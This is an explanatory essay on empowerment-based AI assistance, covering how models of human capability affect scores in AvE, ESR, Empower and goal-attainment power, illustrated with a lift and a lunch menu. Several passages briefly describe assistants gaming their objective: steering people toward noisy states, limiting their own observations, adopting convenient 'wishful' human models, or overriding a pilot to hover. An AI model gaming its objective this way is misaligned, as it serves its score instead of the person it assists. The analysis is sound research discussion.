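# Errors in modeling what people can do when estimating human empowerment

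## How empowerment measures control, and where a model of the person enters

Empowerment measures how much influence an agent has over its own future. It is the maximum information, in bits, that the agent's actions can carry into the states that follow. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *Empowerment* (2005) as a drive that could serve any animal or robot without a designer having to specify a task. In their view, sugar around a bacterium, rank in a group of chimpanzees and money in a bank account all matter because each gives its owner more options.

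In later work, an AI assistant acts to raise the empowerment of the person it is helping rather than its own, so it can be useful without guessing what that person wants. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to an assistant that completes text and code, and gives this advantage as the method's appeal. The assistant still needs a model of what the person can do, called its capability model. If the assistant overrates people, it creates options they cannot use, and if it underrates them, it takes away options they would have used.

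### A lift with eight buttons

Rosa steps into a lift in the lobby of her building. A touchscreen shows eight buttons in four rows of two, one for each floor above. The assistant is the software that decides how the screen looks. The state $s$ is everything relevant about the present situation, which here means that the lift is in the lobby, the doors are open, and the screen shows this layout. Rosa's action $A$ is the button she touches, and $S'$ is the state that follows, here the floor where the doors next open. Her policy is the set of probabilities with which she takes each action in each state. For example, she might press 6, where she lives, nine times in ten, and 2, where a friend lives, the rest of the time. A goal-conditioned policy gives the probability that she presses each button if she wants a particular floor.

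Entropy measures uncertainty about an outcome before anyone observes it:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

If all eight floors are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to pin down one floor in eight. Conditional entropy, $H(X \mid Y)$, is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains on average after one learns $Y$. Mutual information is the difference between the two, and it comes out the same in either direction:

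$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

In a working lift, the button determines the floor, so $H(S' \mid A) = 0$ and $I(A;S')$ equals $H(S')$. This mutual information is 3 bits if Rosa presses all the buttons equally often, but zero if she always presses 6, even though the lift is the same. Channel capacity removes this dependence on habit by taking the largest mutual information that any distribution of actions could produce. For the lift, it is 3 bits whatever Rosa usually does. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) shows that in a world without randomness, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach.

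Why not simply assume that every action is equally likely? *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) has a neat example. An agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. Uniform pressing gives about 0.08 bits, because the odd action hardly ever comes up. The capacity is a full bit, since an agent that wanted to could reach either state at will. (It would have to know which of the hundred actions was the odd one. For a person that may be the whole difficulty.)

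Klyubin and colleagues defined empowerment for $n$ actions in a row, where $n$ is the horizon. $A$ then stands for the entire sequence and $S'$ for what the agent's sensors register at the end of it. For comparing situations, later authors work out the value separately for each starting state:

$$E(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s).$$

Papers on assistance commonly replace the sensor reading with the state of the world. This already makes a small assumption about the person, because it counts effects they may never notice.

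The distribution that achieves the maximum need not match how anyone behaves. In Rosa's lift it gives every button equal probability, though no resident presses them all equally often. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, describe the calculation as removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, call the maximizer "a device for scoring the state". So $E(s) = 3$ means that the lift can transmit three bits of choice from whoever is pressing the buttons. That is the right number for comparing two lifts, but it measures Rosa's control only if she can press whichever button she means to.

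### The person as a channel of their own

Suppose she can't. Rosa has a tremor: her finger always lands in the right row, but on the left or the right button with equal chance. Let $W$ be her intention, the floor she wants. There are now two channels in a row:

$$W \rightarrow A \rightarrow S'.$$

The link from $W$ to $A$ is the person link, which her goal-conditioned policy $p(a \mid w, s)$ describes completely. The link from $A$ to $S'$ is the world link, which the lift describes. If she is equally likely to want any floor, the world link still carries 3 bits, but the person link carries only 2, because her touch shows which row she meant and nothing about the column. The outcome therefore carries 2 bits of information about her intention.

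The general rule follows from writing one quantity in two ways. (Everything here is conditional on the starting state $s$, which I leave out of the formulas.)

The information that intention and action jointly carry about the outcome is

$$I(W,A;S') = I(A;S') + I(W;S' \mid A) = I(W;S') + I(A;S' \mid W).$$

If the intention affects the world only through the action, then $I(W;S' \mid A) = 0$: once the lift has registered a button, what Rosa wanted makes no further difference. Hence

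$$I(W;S') = I(A;S') - I(A;S' \mid W) \le I(A;S').$$

The same argument run from the other end gives $I(W;S') \le I(W;A)$, and so

$$I(W;S') \le \min\{I(W;A),\; I(A;S')\}.$$

The subtracted term, $I(A;S' \mid W)$, is influence that the intention does not explain. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the corresponding term in their more general result "goal-blind influence". For Rosa, the subtracted term is exactly 1 bit, which comes from her tremor. Her slips move the lift as reliably as her deliberate presses do, so a measure that starts from $A$ counts both.

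Standard empowerment starts from $A$, so it measures only the world link and in effect treats the person link as perfect. Suppose the assistant could replace the eight small buttons with four large ones, each serving one floor, and Rosa never misses a large button. By the standard measure, this change would reduce her empowerment from 3 bits to 2, but measured from her intentions, it would stay at 2 bits.

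The minimum is only an upper bound, and the true figure can be well below it. Suppose a fault makes the lift respond to the column of the button and ignore the row. The world link carries 1 bit and Rosa's link carries 2, but she can't control the column, so her intention has no effect on the lift and the true figure is zero. An assistant therefore can't rate the person and the environment separately and take the lower score. It has to determine which distinctions the person can make and whether the environment responds to those.

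A score in bits also reflects only whether outcomes differ, not whether they are the ones the person wanted. Both button layouts score 2 bits, although small buttons take Rosa to the floor she wants half the time, whichever it is, while large ones reliably take her to four floors and never to the other four. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that rewiring an interface so that every goal produces some other goal's outcome can reduce the chance of success to zero without changing the mutual information between goals and outcomes.

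### What a capability model contains

A capability model is an account of the person link. Its parts alter $p(a \mid w, s)$ in different ways:

- Available actions set the ceiling. If Rosa uses a wheelchair and reaches only the lower two rows, four buttons remain and the link carries at most 2 bits.
- Precision is how closely her touches cluster on the button she means. Execution noise, the random difference between the action she intends and the one that occurs, raises $H(A \mid W)$ and so lowers the information that gets through.
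- Timing matters because the world moves on. A press that comes after the doors have shut has the same effect as no press, whatever floor she had in mind.
- Foresight limits how much of a long sequence an intention can shape; actions beyond that point carry nothing of $W$.
- Knowledge determines which intentions she can form and whether she has an action to match them. A floor that needs a code she has never heard of adds nothing.
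- Skill is how reliably she can turn an intention into the right series of actions, and practice sharpens the link over time.

The standard calculation tends to assume too much ability on nearly all of these. In a maze with five possible moves there are 3,125 five-step sequences, and the usual method treats each one as a single action that the agent can choose and carry out. Salge and colleagues open their introduction by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew, and they expect the answer yes, which is fair for someone who can use one. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, count only the options that an artificial agent knows how to use or could learn to use. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that the channel-capacity measure does not account for bounded rationality, and they give their assistant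 a goal-conditioned model of the person instead.

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) offers another place to put such limits, because it defines empowerment as a maximum over a set of possible agents. Restricting the actions, computation or memory of those agents shrinks the set, which can lower the maximum but never raise it. This works well for buttons out of reach, but not for the tremor. Even if the set contains only policies that a trembling hand can produce, one of them still presses all eight buttons equally often, so the score stays at 3 bits. Detecting slips requires a variable for what the person meant to press.

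Whichever form it takes, the person link inside an assistant is a model. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that their bounds apply to the modelled human, and to the real one only as far as the model is accurate.

### Acting blind and acting with feedback

The inequality above assumes open-loop action, in which the person chooses an action sequence in advance and carries it out regardless of what happens along the way. But people mostly act closed-loop, adjusting their actions in response to what they observe.

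Open-loop empowerment can miss all of a person's control. A faulty timer leaves Rosa's hall lamp on or off at random just before she gets home, and a button toggles it. If she must decide whether to press before seeing the lamp, it ends up on half the time whatever she decides, so her open-loop empowerment is zero. If she looks first, she gets whichever state she wants, which is 1 bit. The two-link bound also fails here. Whether she wants light or darkness, she presses half the time, so her presses are independent of both her intention and the lamp's final state. Both $I(W;A)$ and $I(A;S')$ are therefore zero, yet $I(W;S')$ is 1 bit. The derivation assumed that the outcome is independent of the intention once the action is known. That assumption fails when she responds to the lamp, because its earlier state affects both what she does and what her action brings about.

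The repair is directed information, which adds up, step by step, what the actions so far contribute to the next state beyond what earlier states already revealed:

$$I(A_{1:n} \rightarrow S_{1:n}) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} I(A_{1:t}; S_t \mid S_{1:t-1}).$$

For the lamp, this gives the correct value, 1 bit. Abel and colleagues credit Capdepuy with rebuilding empowerment on this quantity, and they show that the 2005 definition is the special case in which the agents are open-loop. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the same quantity to prove the closed-loop counterpart of the bound on the world link. In this version, the information that a person's goal carries into the whole course of events is at most the directed information from their actions, which is at most their closed-loop empowerment.

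Experiments by Gregor and colleagues suggest that feedback matters wherever there is noise, although Salge and colleagues had guessed in 2013 that it would make little difference in most scenarios. Gregor and colleagues trained agents in grid worlds that pushed the agent in a random direction after each step, and converted the resulting empowerment into a rough number of reachable states. In a four-room world 25 squares on a side, agents that committed to 25 steps in advance could reach about 4.7 states, while agents that watched where they were going could reach about 45.9. In another world, moves sometimes failed and a wrong move led to a trap. An agent that looked where it was going could cross the open square safely, but open-loop empowerment in the square was low and fell as the sequences grew longer, so a narrow corridor scored best. An assistant that used the open-loop score for a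 person who can see and is paying attention would steer them into the corridor.

Those results are ten years old, and practice remains divided. Abel and colleagues start from the feedback, or closed-loop, version, while *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) still defines the single-agent measure over open-loop sequences, which are simpler to compute. For an assistant, choosing between the two is part of modeling what a person can do. The open-loop formula describes someone who can't observe anything while acting. The closed-loop formula, at least in the fully observable form that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use, describes someone who sees the complete state at every step and can respond before the next one. Where a real person falls between them depends partly on how long a step lasts. Rosa has ample time to look at the lamp and decide if a step lasts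 a minute, but no time if it lasts a tenth of a second.

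## How existing methods represent the person being helped

An assistant that tries to raise someone's empowerment must represent the person link, the step from what the person wants to what they do. Existing methods represent it with random actions, the person's own recent behavior, a language model's predictions, or an explicit formula for how people choose. This choice determines which human limits can lower the empowerment score. For example, if a person's tremor doesn't change the score, the assistant has no reason to address it.

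### Random actions

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, built what they believe to be the first assistant to apply the idea behind empowerment successfully with real users. (AvE is short for Assistance via Empowerment.) They train it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and they add a bonus to the reward:

$$R(s_a, s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a, s_h) + c_{\text{emp}}\,E_{\text{human}}(s_h).$$

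Here $s_a$ and $s_h$ are the states of the assistant and the person, $R_{\text{original}}$ is the reward for general goals such as avoiding collisions, and $c_{\text{emp}}$ is the weight on the person's empowerment. The assistant knows neither the person's goal nor their policy, so it treats their actions as part of how the world changes.

In a sketch in the paper, a robot controls four doors. Opening all four gains nothing over opening two, because one door is too small for the person and two others lead to the same place. The capability model here includes the size of the person's body, which somebody has to supply.

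In a grid-world experiment, a simulated person walks greedily toward a goal, hemmed in by blocks that only the assistant can move. The assistant assumes that the person can step into any free neighboring square, and it estimates the person's empowerment as the logarithm of the number of distinct end states in 1,000 sampled trajectories. With blocks on all four sides, the person reached the goal in all 100 trials, in 4.8 steps on average. An assistant that tried to infer the goal from a shortlist of two was faster when the shortlist included the true goal (100% success, in 2.57 steps on average). When the true goal was missing, its success rate fell to 55%, because it sometimes put a block on top of the goal and left the person waiting beside it. These results are a good argument against relying on a shortlist but weak evidence about capability errors, because the simulated person really could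 step into any free square.

Du and colleagues studied real users with Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land between two flags. The lander's position varies continuously, so counting end states makes no sense, and computing a channel capacity takes too long while someone is playing. Instead of using either measure, they run ten trajectories of random actions from each state and compute the variance of the lander's final positions.

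Variance has two sources:

$$\mathrm{Var}(S') = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[S' \mid A]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(S' \mid A)\big].$$

The first term on the right side is the spread that comes from choosing different actions. The second is noise, the spread that remains once the action is fixed. Variance includes this noise, while mutual information subtracts it. If the noise is equally strong everywhere, it adds the same amount to every state and doesn't change their ranking, which is why Du and colleagues state the assumption that noise is uniform and weak relative to the signal. If noise differs between states, an assistant could raise the bonus by steering the person toward states where outcomes are more random.

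Variance also grows with the distance between outcomes, while empowerment measures only how much choice a person has among them. Suppose half the buttons in Rosa's lift went to floor 1 and half to floor 8. Random pressing would give a variance of 12.25 in the floor number, compared with 5.25 when all eight floors are available. The lift with two destinations would have the higher variance, even though it gives Rosa 1 bit of empowerment instead of 3.

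The random trajectories don't depend on who is playing, so the bonus in a given state is the same for a fast pilot and a slow one. Du and colleagues tested the copilot with four simulated pilots, made by impairing a program that has access to the flags' locations and lands 58.2% of the time on its own. The baseline copilot learned in the same way but without the bonus.

| Pilot | Impairment | Lands alone | With baseline copilot | With AvE copilot |
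|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Laggy | Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Sensor | Steers left and right but never fires the main engine | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Noop | Does nothing | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |

Each percentage is an average over ten training runs with the copilot that worked best for that pilot, so the figures somewhat overstate typical performance, but the contrast between Noisy and Laggy is still informative. Compared with the baseline, the bonus more than tripled the success rate of Noisy, the pilot with execution noise, but did not help Laggy, the pilot with slow reactions. Du and colleagues had expected the bonus to help because a steadier lander is easier to control. Steadying the lander helps with some impairments more than others, and the bonus can't be adjusted to the impairment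 because it contains no description of one.

Twenty people then played 50 games with each copilot, after 25 games of practice. They landed 33% of the time with the AvE copilot and 17% with the baseline (p < 0.0001). They also agreed more strongly that the AvE copilot made parts of the task easier. It is less clear whether they had more control. They rated their control of the lander at 4.7 out of 7 with AvE and 3.6 without, but the difference isn't significant after correcting for the number of questions (p = 0.175). In their comments, they described more stability but less control over the left and right thrusters.

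The weight on the bonus was only 0.001. When the weight was too large, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered. This may be because a landed craft has almost no spread of end states, so a copilot rewarded mostly for spread would avoid landing.

### Present behavior

Random actions give a person credit for reaching places they never go. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, go the other way and count only the influence that the person's present behavior has. They call this effective empowerment, and their method for raising it Empowerment via Successor Representations, or ESR. With $\pi_H$ for the person's policy and $\pi_R$ for the assistant's, the objective is

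$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a_t^H; s^+ \mid s_t)\right].$$

$s^+$ is a state a random number of steps ahead. The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead it tends to be, which is about ten steps when $\gamma = 0.9$. The formula contains no maximum, and the actions are the ones the person takes while working with this assistant.

If Rosa presses 6 nine times in ten and 2 otherwise, her effective empowerment in the lift is 0.47 bits, although the lift's eight buttons allow up to 3. Removing the six buttons she never presses would not change this measure. That could be a sensible simplification if she has no business on those floors, or a serious loss if she ignores them because nobody has told her what is there.

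Suppose she always wants floor 6, but her tremor makes her finger land on 5 or 6 with equal chance. Her effective empowerment is then one bit, and it would be zero without the tremor. Like standard empowerment, the measure counts slips as control, so an assistant that prevented them would lower its own score.

The estimation is clever, and it needs no list of what the person can do. ESR trains three neural networks, each of which turns its input into a vector. One, $\phi$, takes the state and both parties' actions. Another, $\phi'$, takes the state and the assistant's action but not the person's. The last, $\psi$, takes a later state. In contrastive learning, the networks see many situations and many later states, and training pushes up the inner product for pairs that came from the same episode and pushes it down for mismatched pairs. After enough training, and up to a constant,

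$$\phi(s, a^R, a^H)^{\top}\psi(g) = \log \frac{P(g \mid s, a^R, a^H)}{P(g)}, \qquad \phi'(s, a^R)^{\top}\psi(g) = \log \frac{P(g \mid s, a^R)}{P(g)}.$$

Subtracting one from the other gives the logarithm of $P(g \mid s, a^R, a^H)/P(g \mid s, a^R)$, whose average is the mutual information in the objective. The assistant therefore earns reward when knowing what the person just did makes the future easier to predict. Reinforcement learning then trains it to bring about such situations.

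Stronger assumptions about the person come in only when Myers and colleagues ask whether a higher score helps someone get what they want. For that proof they assume that the person is Boltzmann-rational, which means that the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

$$\pi_H(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a)\big),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the reward the person can expect after taking action $a$ and $\beta$ sets how reliably they pick the best one. They also assume "skill coverage", meaning that the person's possible goals spread evenly over all the states of the world, and that every state is reachable given enough time. Under these conditions, for a sufficiently long horizon,

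$$\mathcal{E}^{1/2} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J},$$

where $\mathcal{J}$ is the person's average reward over all those goals. A high score therefore guarantees some reward. The guarantee is looser than it looks. For a given score, it promises less as $\beta$ rises, and the algorithm never estimates $\beta$, so no assistant could work out what its score promises a particular user. Nor do anyone's goals spread evenly over all states. Most arrangements of the dust in Rosa's flat are of no interest to her.

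In experiments, ESR handled larger problems better than AvE did. The two methods performed about equally on the original grid world with two blocks. On harder versions with up to ten blocks, ESR did much better, and AvE did worse than an assistant acting at random. The same happened in Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare dishes in a shared kitchen. In one cramped layout, ESR scored 91.3 points, random assistance 69.3 and AvE 5.1. In two roomier layouts, ESR beat random assistance by narrower margins, 72.0 to 59.4 and 8.4 to 6.0.

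The other player in Overcooked was a program trained by imitation. Myers and colleagues say they did not test the method with real humans, whose policies may differ from the simulated ones. They list two more conditions that matter outside a game: the assistant must be able to see the person's actions and must share the same view of the state. An assistant that can limit its own observations may be able to raise the score that way instead of by helping.

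### A language model's predictions

ESR has to learn on the job, by trial and error with its partner. *Empower*, the method that Ellis, Myers and colleagues present in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, avoids this by learning from finished text. It trains an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. The reasoning starts from effective empowerment over a single step, where the person's action is the next token $\ell^H_{n+1}$ (a word or piece of a word) and the future is the text $\ell^+$ that follows:

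$$I(\ell^H_{n+1}; \ell^+ \mid \ell_{1:n}) \le H(\ell^H_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n}) \approx -\log \hat\pi(\ell^H_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n}).$$

The inequality holds because an action can't carry more information than there is uncertainty about it. The approximation replaces the average uncertainty with the surprise of one token, as scored by a language model $\hat\pi$. If the next stretch of text is predictable under $\hat\pi$, the programmer would exert little influence by typing it, so the assistant may as well type it for them.

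That gives a rule for choosing training examples. Take a program, cut it at a random point, and train the assistant to produce the longest continuation that satisfies

$$-\log_2 \hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta.$$

The threshold $\eta$ limits total surprise, which is equivalent to requiring that the model give the whole continuation a probability above $2^{-\eta}$. Say the next four tokens have probabilities 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50, each given the ones before. The running products are 0.98, 0.93, 0.84 and 0.42. With $\eta = 0.32$, the cut-off is 0.80, so the example ends after three tokens, and the assistant learns to stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

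*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* uses a pre-trained language model to represent the programmer. Its project page states the assumption that such a model is a reasonable estimator of how uncertain the person's next action is. In the experiments, that model is the assistant itself before training, and it sees the code so far but not the problem that the code is meant to solve. The method uses the same model for everyone, and the paper's lay summary at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, describes training on "text that it is confident every human would write". A beginner might be unable to write boilerplate that the model predicts easily, and a specialist might find code obvious that the model does not predict, but these differences cannot change where a suggestion stops.

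Using entropy in place of influence also gives weight to choices that don't affect the outcome. A programmer who is equally likely to call a variable `i` or `j` has one bit of entropy at that point. The score includes that bit like any other, although the program runs the same either way.

Ellis and colleagues first tested the method on 554 competitive programming problems, using another language model in place of the programmer. That model could accept or reject each suggestion and then write up to ten tokens of its own. They compared *Empower* with untrained assistants, some limited to short suggestions, and with assistants trained on continuations of fixed or random length. The main measure was the share of finished programs that passed every test.

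| Simulated programmer | Assistant | *Empower* | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

*Empower* came first in every row, but its margin depends heavily on which model simulates the programmer. For the smaller Qwen assistant, changing the simulated programmer cut the lead from nearly eight points to two, which is about one standard error. The simulated programmers were also unusually easy to model, because each assistant was trained on 4,138 solutions written by the same model that later simulated the programmer.

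The discounted pass rate, one of the other measures, builds in a guess about people's abilities. It multiplies each success by $0.999^{\,0.1 r + 0.5 w}$, where $r$ is the number of tokens the programmer had to read and $w$ the number they had to write, so reading a token counts a fifth as much as writing one. Ellis and colleagues chose the constants to reflect the idea that checking is often easier than producing, but it may not be easier for someone reading code they don't understand.

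*Empower* was then tested with 18 real programmers against an untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Each programmer spent 25 minutes on a Python problem alone, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each assistant, in random order and without knowing which was which. Fourteen of the 18 (78%, p = 0.015) said they would enjoy using *Empower* more. Participants accepted 8.08% of *Empower*'s suggestions and 6.18% of the other assistant's (p = 0.0002), and later deleted 9.56 characters per accepted suggestion with *Empower* and 12.91 with the other. *Empower* made fewer suggestions per person (about 208, compared with about 333), and they were about half as long. Participants didn't find *Empower*'s suggestions significantly more relevant.

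People's preference for an assistant that interrupts less and stops sooner supports the stopping rule, at least against a fairly verbose competitor. It is weaker support for the language model as a model of the programmer, because the threshold had to change. In simulation, the cut-off was a probability of 4 in 5, but a pilot study led Ellis and colleagues to use $\eta = 4$, which lets through any continuation with a probability above 1 in 16. The results they report for real users concern preference and editing, so they don't show whether anyone solved more problems or understood the code better.

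### An explicit formula for choice

None of these methods has a variable for the person's goal. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) adds one. The assistant predicts how the person would act under each of a wide set of possible goals, without trying to work out which one they actually have.

The prediction mixes habit with deliberate but imperfect choice. For a person with goal $g$ in state $s$,

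$$\pi_h(a \mid s, g) = \nu\,\pi_h^0(a \mid s, g) + (1-\nu)\,\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,g,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,g,a')}}.$$

With probability $\nu$ the person follows a default policy $\pi_h^0$, which can include social norms. Otherwise they make a Boltzmann choice. All the parameters may vary with the situation, so an assistant that can influence the situation has a reason to put people where $\beta$ is high, meaning they choose well.

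The value $Q$ is the person's own estimate of their chances, and it is deliberately pessimistic: it assumes that the assistant will take the worst action its commitments allow. Heitzig and Potham write that this assumption is "not for realism". It is meant to give the assistant a reason to make commitments, because a person who can rely on the assistant will act with more confidence and reach more goals. Unlike the capability models in the other methods, this one is designed partly to improve the assistant's behavior, as well as to describe the person.

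The assistant's own estimate of the person's chances is separate. In the 2026 version of the theory, Heitzig and Potham write it as $C$, the attainment capability, and define it by a recursion:

$$C^g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ satisfies } g,\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is final and does not satisfy } g,\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[C^g(s')\big] & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The calculation starts from the final states and works backwards. At each step the expectation runs over what happens next if the person behaves as predicted for goal $g$ and the assistant follows its own policy. The result is the probability that the person reaches the goal, with a discount $\gamma_h$ for each step of delay. Goal-attainment power adds up the goals:

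$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C^g(s)^{\zeta}.$$

The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, which favors a few reliable options over many unreliable ones. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2. If the person can reach any of $k$ goals with certainty, $I$ is $\log_2 k$, the same as empowerment.

This measure distinguishes the two button layouts that mutual information scores equally. Given Rosa's tremor, and ignoring the discount, the eight small buttons score $\log_2(8 \times 0.5^2) = 1$ bit and the four large ones score $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, so the assistant would install the large buttons. Habit also lowers the score. If Rosa had steady hands but pressed 6 out of habit one time in five, whatever she wanted, her power with the small buttons would be $\log_2(7 \times 0.8^2 + 1)$, or about 2.45 bits.

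For a perfectly rational person there is a tidy relation to empowerment. Take a single choice in which each outcome is a goal, and set $\zeta = 1$. A rational person picks the best action for each goal, so $C^{s'} = \max_a P(s' \mid a)$ and $I = \log_2 Z$, where $Z = \sum_{s'} \max_a P(s' \mid a)$. Empowerment can't exceed this. To see why, define the distribution $q(s') = \max_a P(s' \mid a)/Z$. The ratio $P(s' \mid a)/q(s')$ is never more than $Z$, so the outcomes of any action diverge from $q$ by at most $\log_2 Z$ bits. The mutual information between action and outcome is at most the average of those divergences. Hence $E \le I$. (For larger $\zeta$ a similar bound holds, against a version of empowerment with a penalty for unpredictable outcomes.)

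Under bounded rationality, the person no longer takes the best action every time. An average over their likely actions replaces each maximum in $Z$, so $I$ falls. Empowerment leaves out the person link, so $E$ does not change, and the bound no longer holds. Suppose Rosa has steady hands but chooses by the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 3$, and values the right floor at 1 and the others at 0. She presses the right button 74% of the time, so even with $\zeta = 1$, $I$ is 2.57 bits, while $E$ is still 3. At $\beta = 0$ she presses at random, and $I$ is zero. Heitzig and Potham derive that an assistant using $I$ would limit the length of menus and sometimes ask for confirmation.

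The measure's weakness is that it depends on a policy that somebody has to provide. The 2026 paper takes this policy as given, and its worked examples use either a Boltzmann choice or a fixed rate of random error. Neither paper tests the measure with users. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking", in which the assistant forms a convenient but inaccurate model, particularly of human behavior. This is a risk because $I$ rises whenever the predicted person becomes more capable, whether or not the actual person does.

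| Method | Stand-in for the person | Which limits can lower the score | What it misses | Real users tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AvE | Random actions | Actions missing from the list | Precision, speed and knowledge; counts noise as control | 20 |
| ESR | Present behavior | Anything that makes actions less varied or less consequential | Options the person could use but doesn't; counts slips as control | None |
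| *Empower* | A language model's predictions | Only those that make text more predictable to the model | Differences in skill between programmers | 18 |
| Goal-attainment power | A goal-conditioned policy | Any limit written into the policy | Errors in the policy | None |

### How the scores fit together

The closed-loop bound that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved in November 2026 has a further term at its lower end, which ties it to goal-attainment power. With $G$ for the person's goal and $\xi$ for the whole course of events from state $s$, the full chain is

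$$B(s) \;\le\; I(G; \xi \mid s) \;\le\; I(A \rightarrow \xi \mid s) \;\le\; E(s).$$

AvE's variance is a rough substitute for a quantity like the empowerment on the right, and ESR's effective empowerment is conceptually similar to the directed information next to it. The term $I(G;\xi \mid s)$, "goal revelation", is how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching what happens. $B(s)$ is a lower bound that comes from goal-attainment power.

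The floor rests on a simple guessing strategy. Suppose $N$ goals are equally likely and no course of events satisfies two of them. An observer who assumes that the person wanted whatever they got will be right at least a fraction $2^{I(s)}/N$ of the time, and so wrong with a probability of at most $P = 1 - 2^{I(s)}/N$. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts a limit on error into a minimum amount of information:

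$$B(s) = \log_2 N - h(P) - P\log_2(N-1),$$

where $h(P)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $P$. (If $P$ is as bad as random guessing, the floor is zero.) For Rosa's tremor and the eight small buttons, with $\zeta = 1$, the chain reads $0.60 \le 2 \le 3 \le 3$.

A high value for one term in the chain doesn't guarantee high values for the terms to its left. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case with four goals, seven switches and three time steps. The assistant can either make the switches respond to the person or make the goals reachable. The first option gives the person 9 bits of empowerment and the second about 3.7, so an assistant that maximizes empowerment chooses the first. The person can then flip the switches in hundreds of combinations but can't reach any of the goals.

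That case is contrived, so they also generated 50,000 random states in which every outcome was a goal and the person always took the best action. Even for this person, who had no limitations, the choice of score often changed which state ranked best. Empowerment and goal revelation ranked the same state best in 57.8% of groups of 50 states, and goal revelation and the floor did so in 41.8%. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274.

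The chain of bounds holds only for the modeled human, because every term except empowerment depends on the goal-conditioned policy. This matters when the person has limitations that the model omits. For example, if an assistant's model omits Rosa's tremor, the assistant would treat all eight floors as reachable for her and compute a guaranteed minimum of 3 bits of goal revelation, although her real presses reveal only 2 bits. A second lower bound can be estimated from interaction logs, without predicting what people would do in pursuit of goals they don't hold.

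## What an assistant does when it overrates or underrates a person

An error in the capability model does harm once the assistant acts on it. Heitzig and Potham analyze two small decisions that make the harm easy to calculate: how many options to offer someone, and how many times to ask them to confirm an order. In both cases the assistant maximizes goal-attainment power, which allows for human limits, but it can still choose badly if it estimates those limits incorrectly.

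### The length of a menu

Rosa orders lunch on a screen, and the assistant decides how many dishes, $k$, the screen lists. She values the dish she wants at 1 and the others at 0, and she chooses by the Boltzmann rule. If her dish is on the list, she gets it with probability

$$C = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + k - 1}.$$

Each extra dish adds 1 to the denominator, so it makes every other dish a little harder to get. Any of the $k$ dishes might be the one she wants, and her power is

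$$I(k) = \log_2\big(k\,C^{\zeta}\big) = \log_2 k + \zeta \log_2 e^{\beta} - \zeta \log_2\big(e^{\beta} + k - 1\big).$$

A longer menu raises the first term and lowers the total through the last. The two effects balance where the derivative is zero:

$$\frac{1}{k} = \frac{\zeta}{e^{\beta} + k - 1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k^* = \frac{e^{\beta} - 1}{\zeta - 1}.$$

An assistant that maximized standard empowerment would see only $\log_2 k$ and would keep adding dishes.

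With $\zeta = 2$, the best length is $e^{\beta} - 1$, which rounds to 19 dishes if $\beta = 3$ and two if $\beta = 1$. The table gives Rosa's power and her chance of getting the dish she wants if it is listed.

| Rosa's actual $\beta$ | Two dishes | 19 dishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73%, 0.10 bits | 13%, −1.61 bits |
| 3 | 95%, 0.86 bits | 53%, 2.40 bits |

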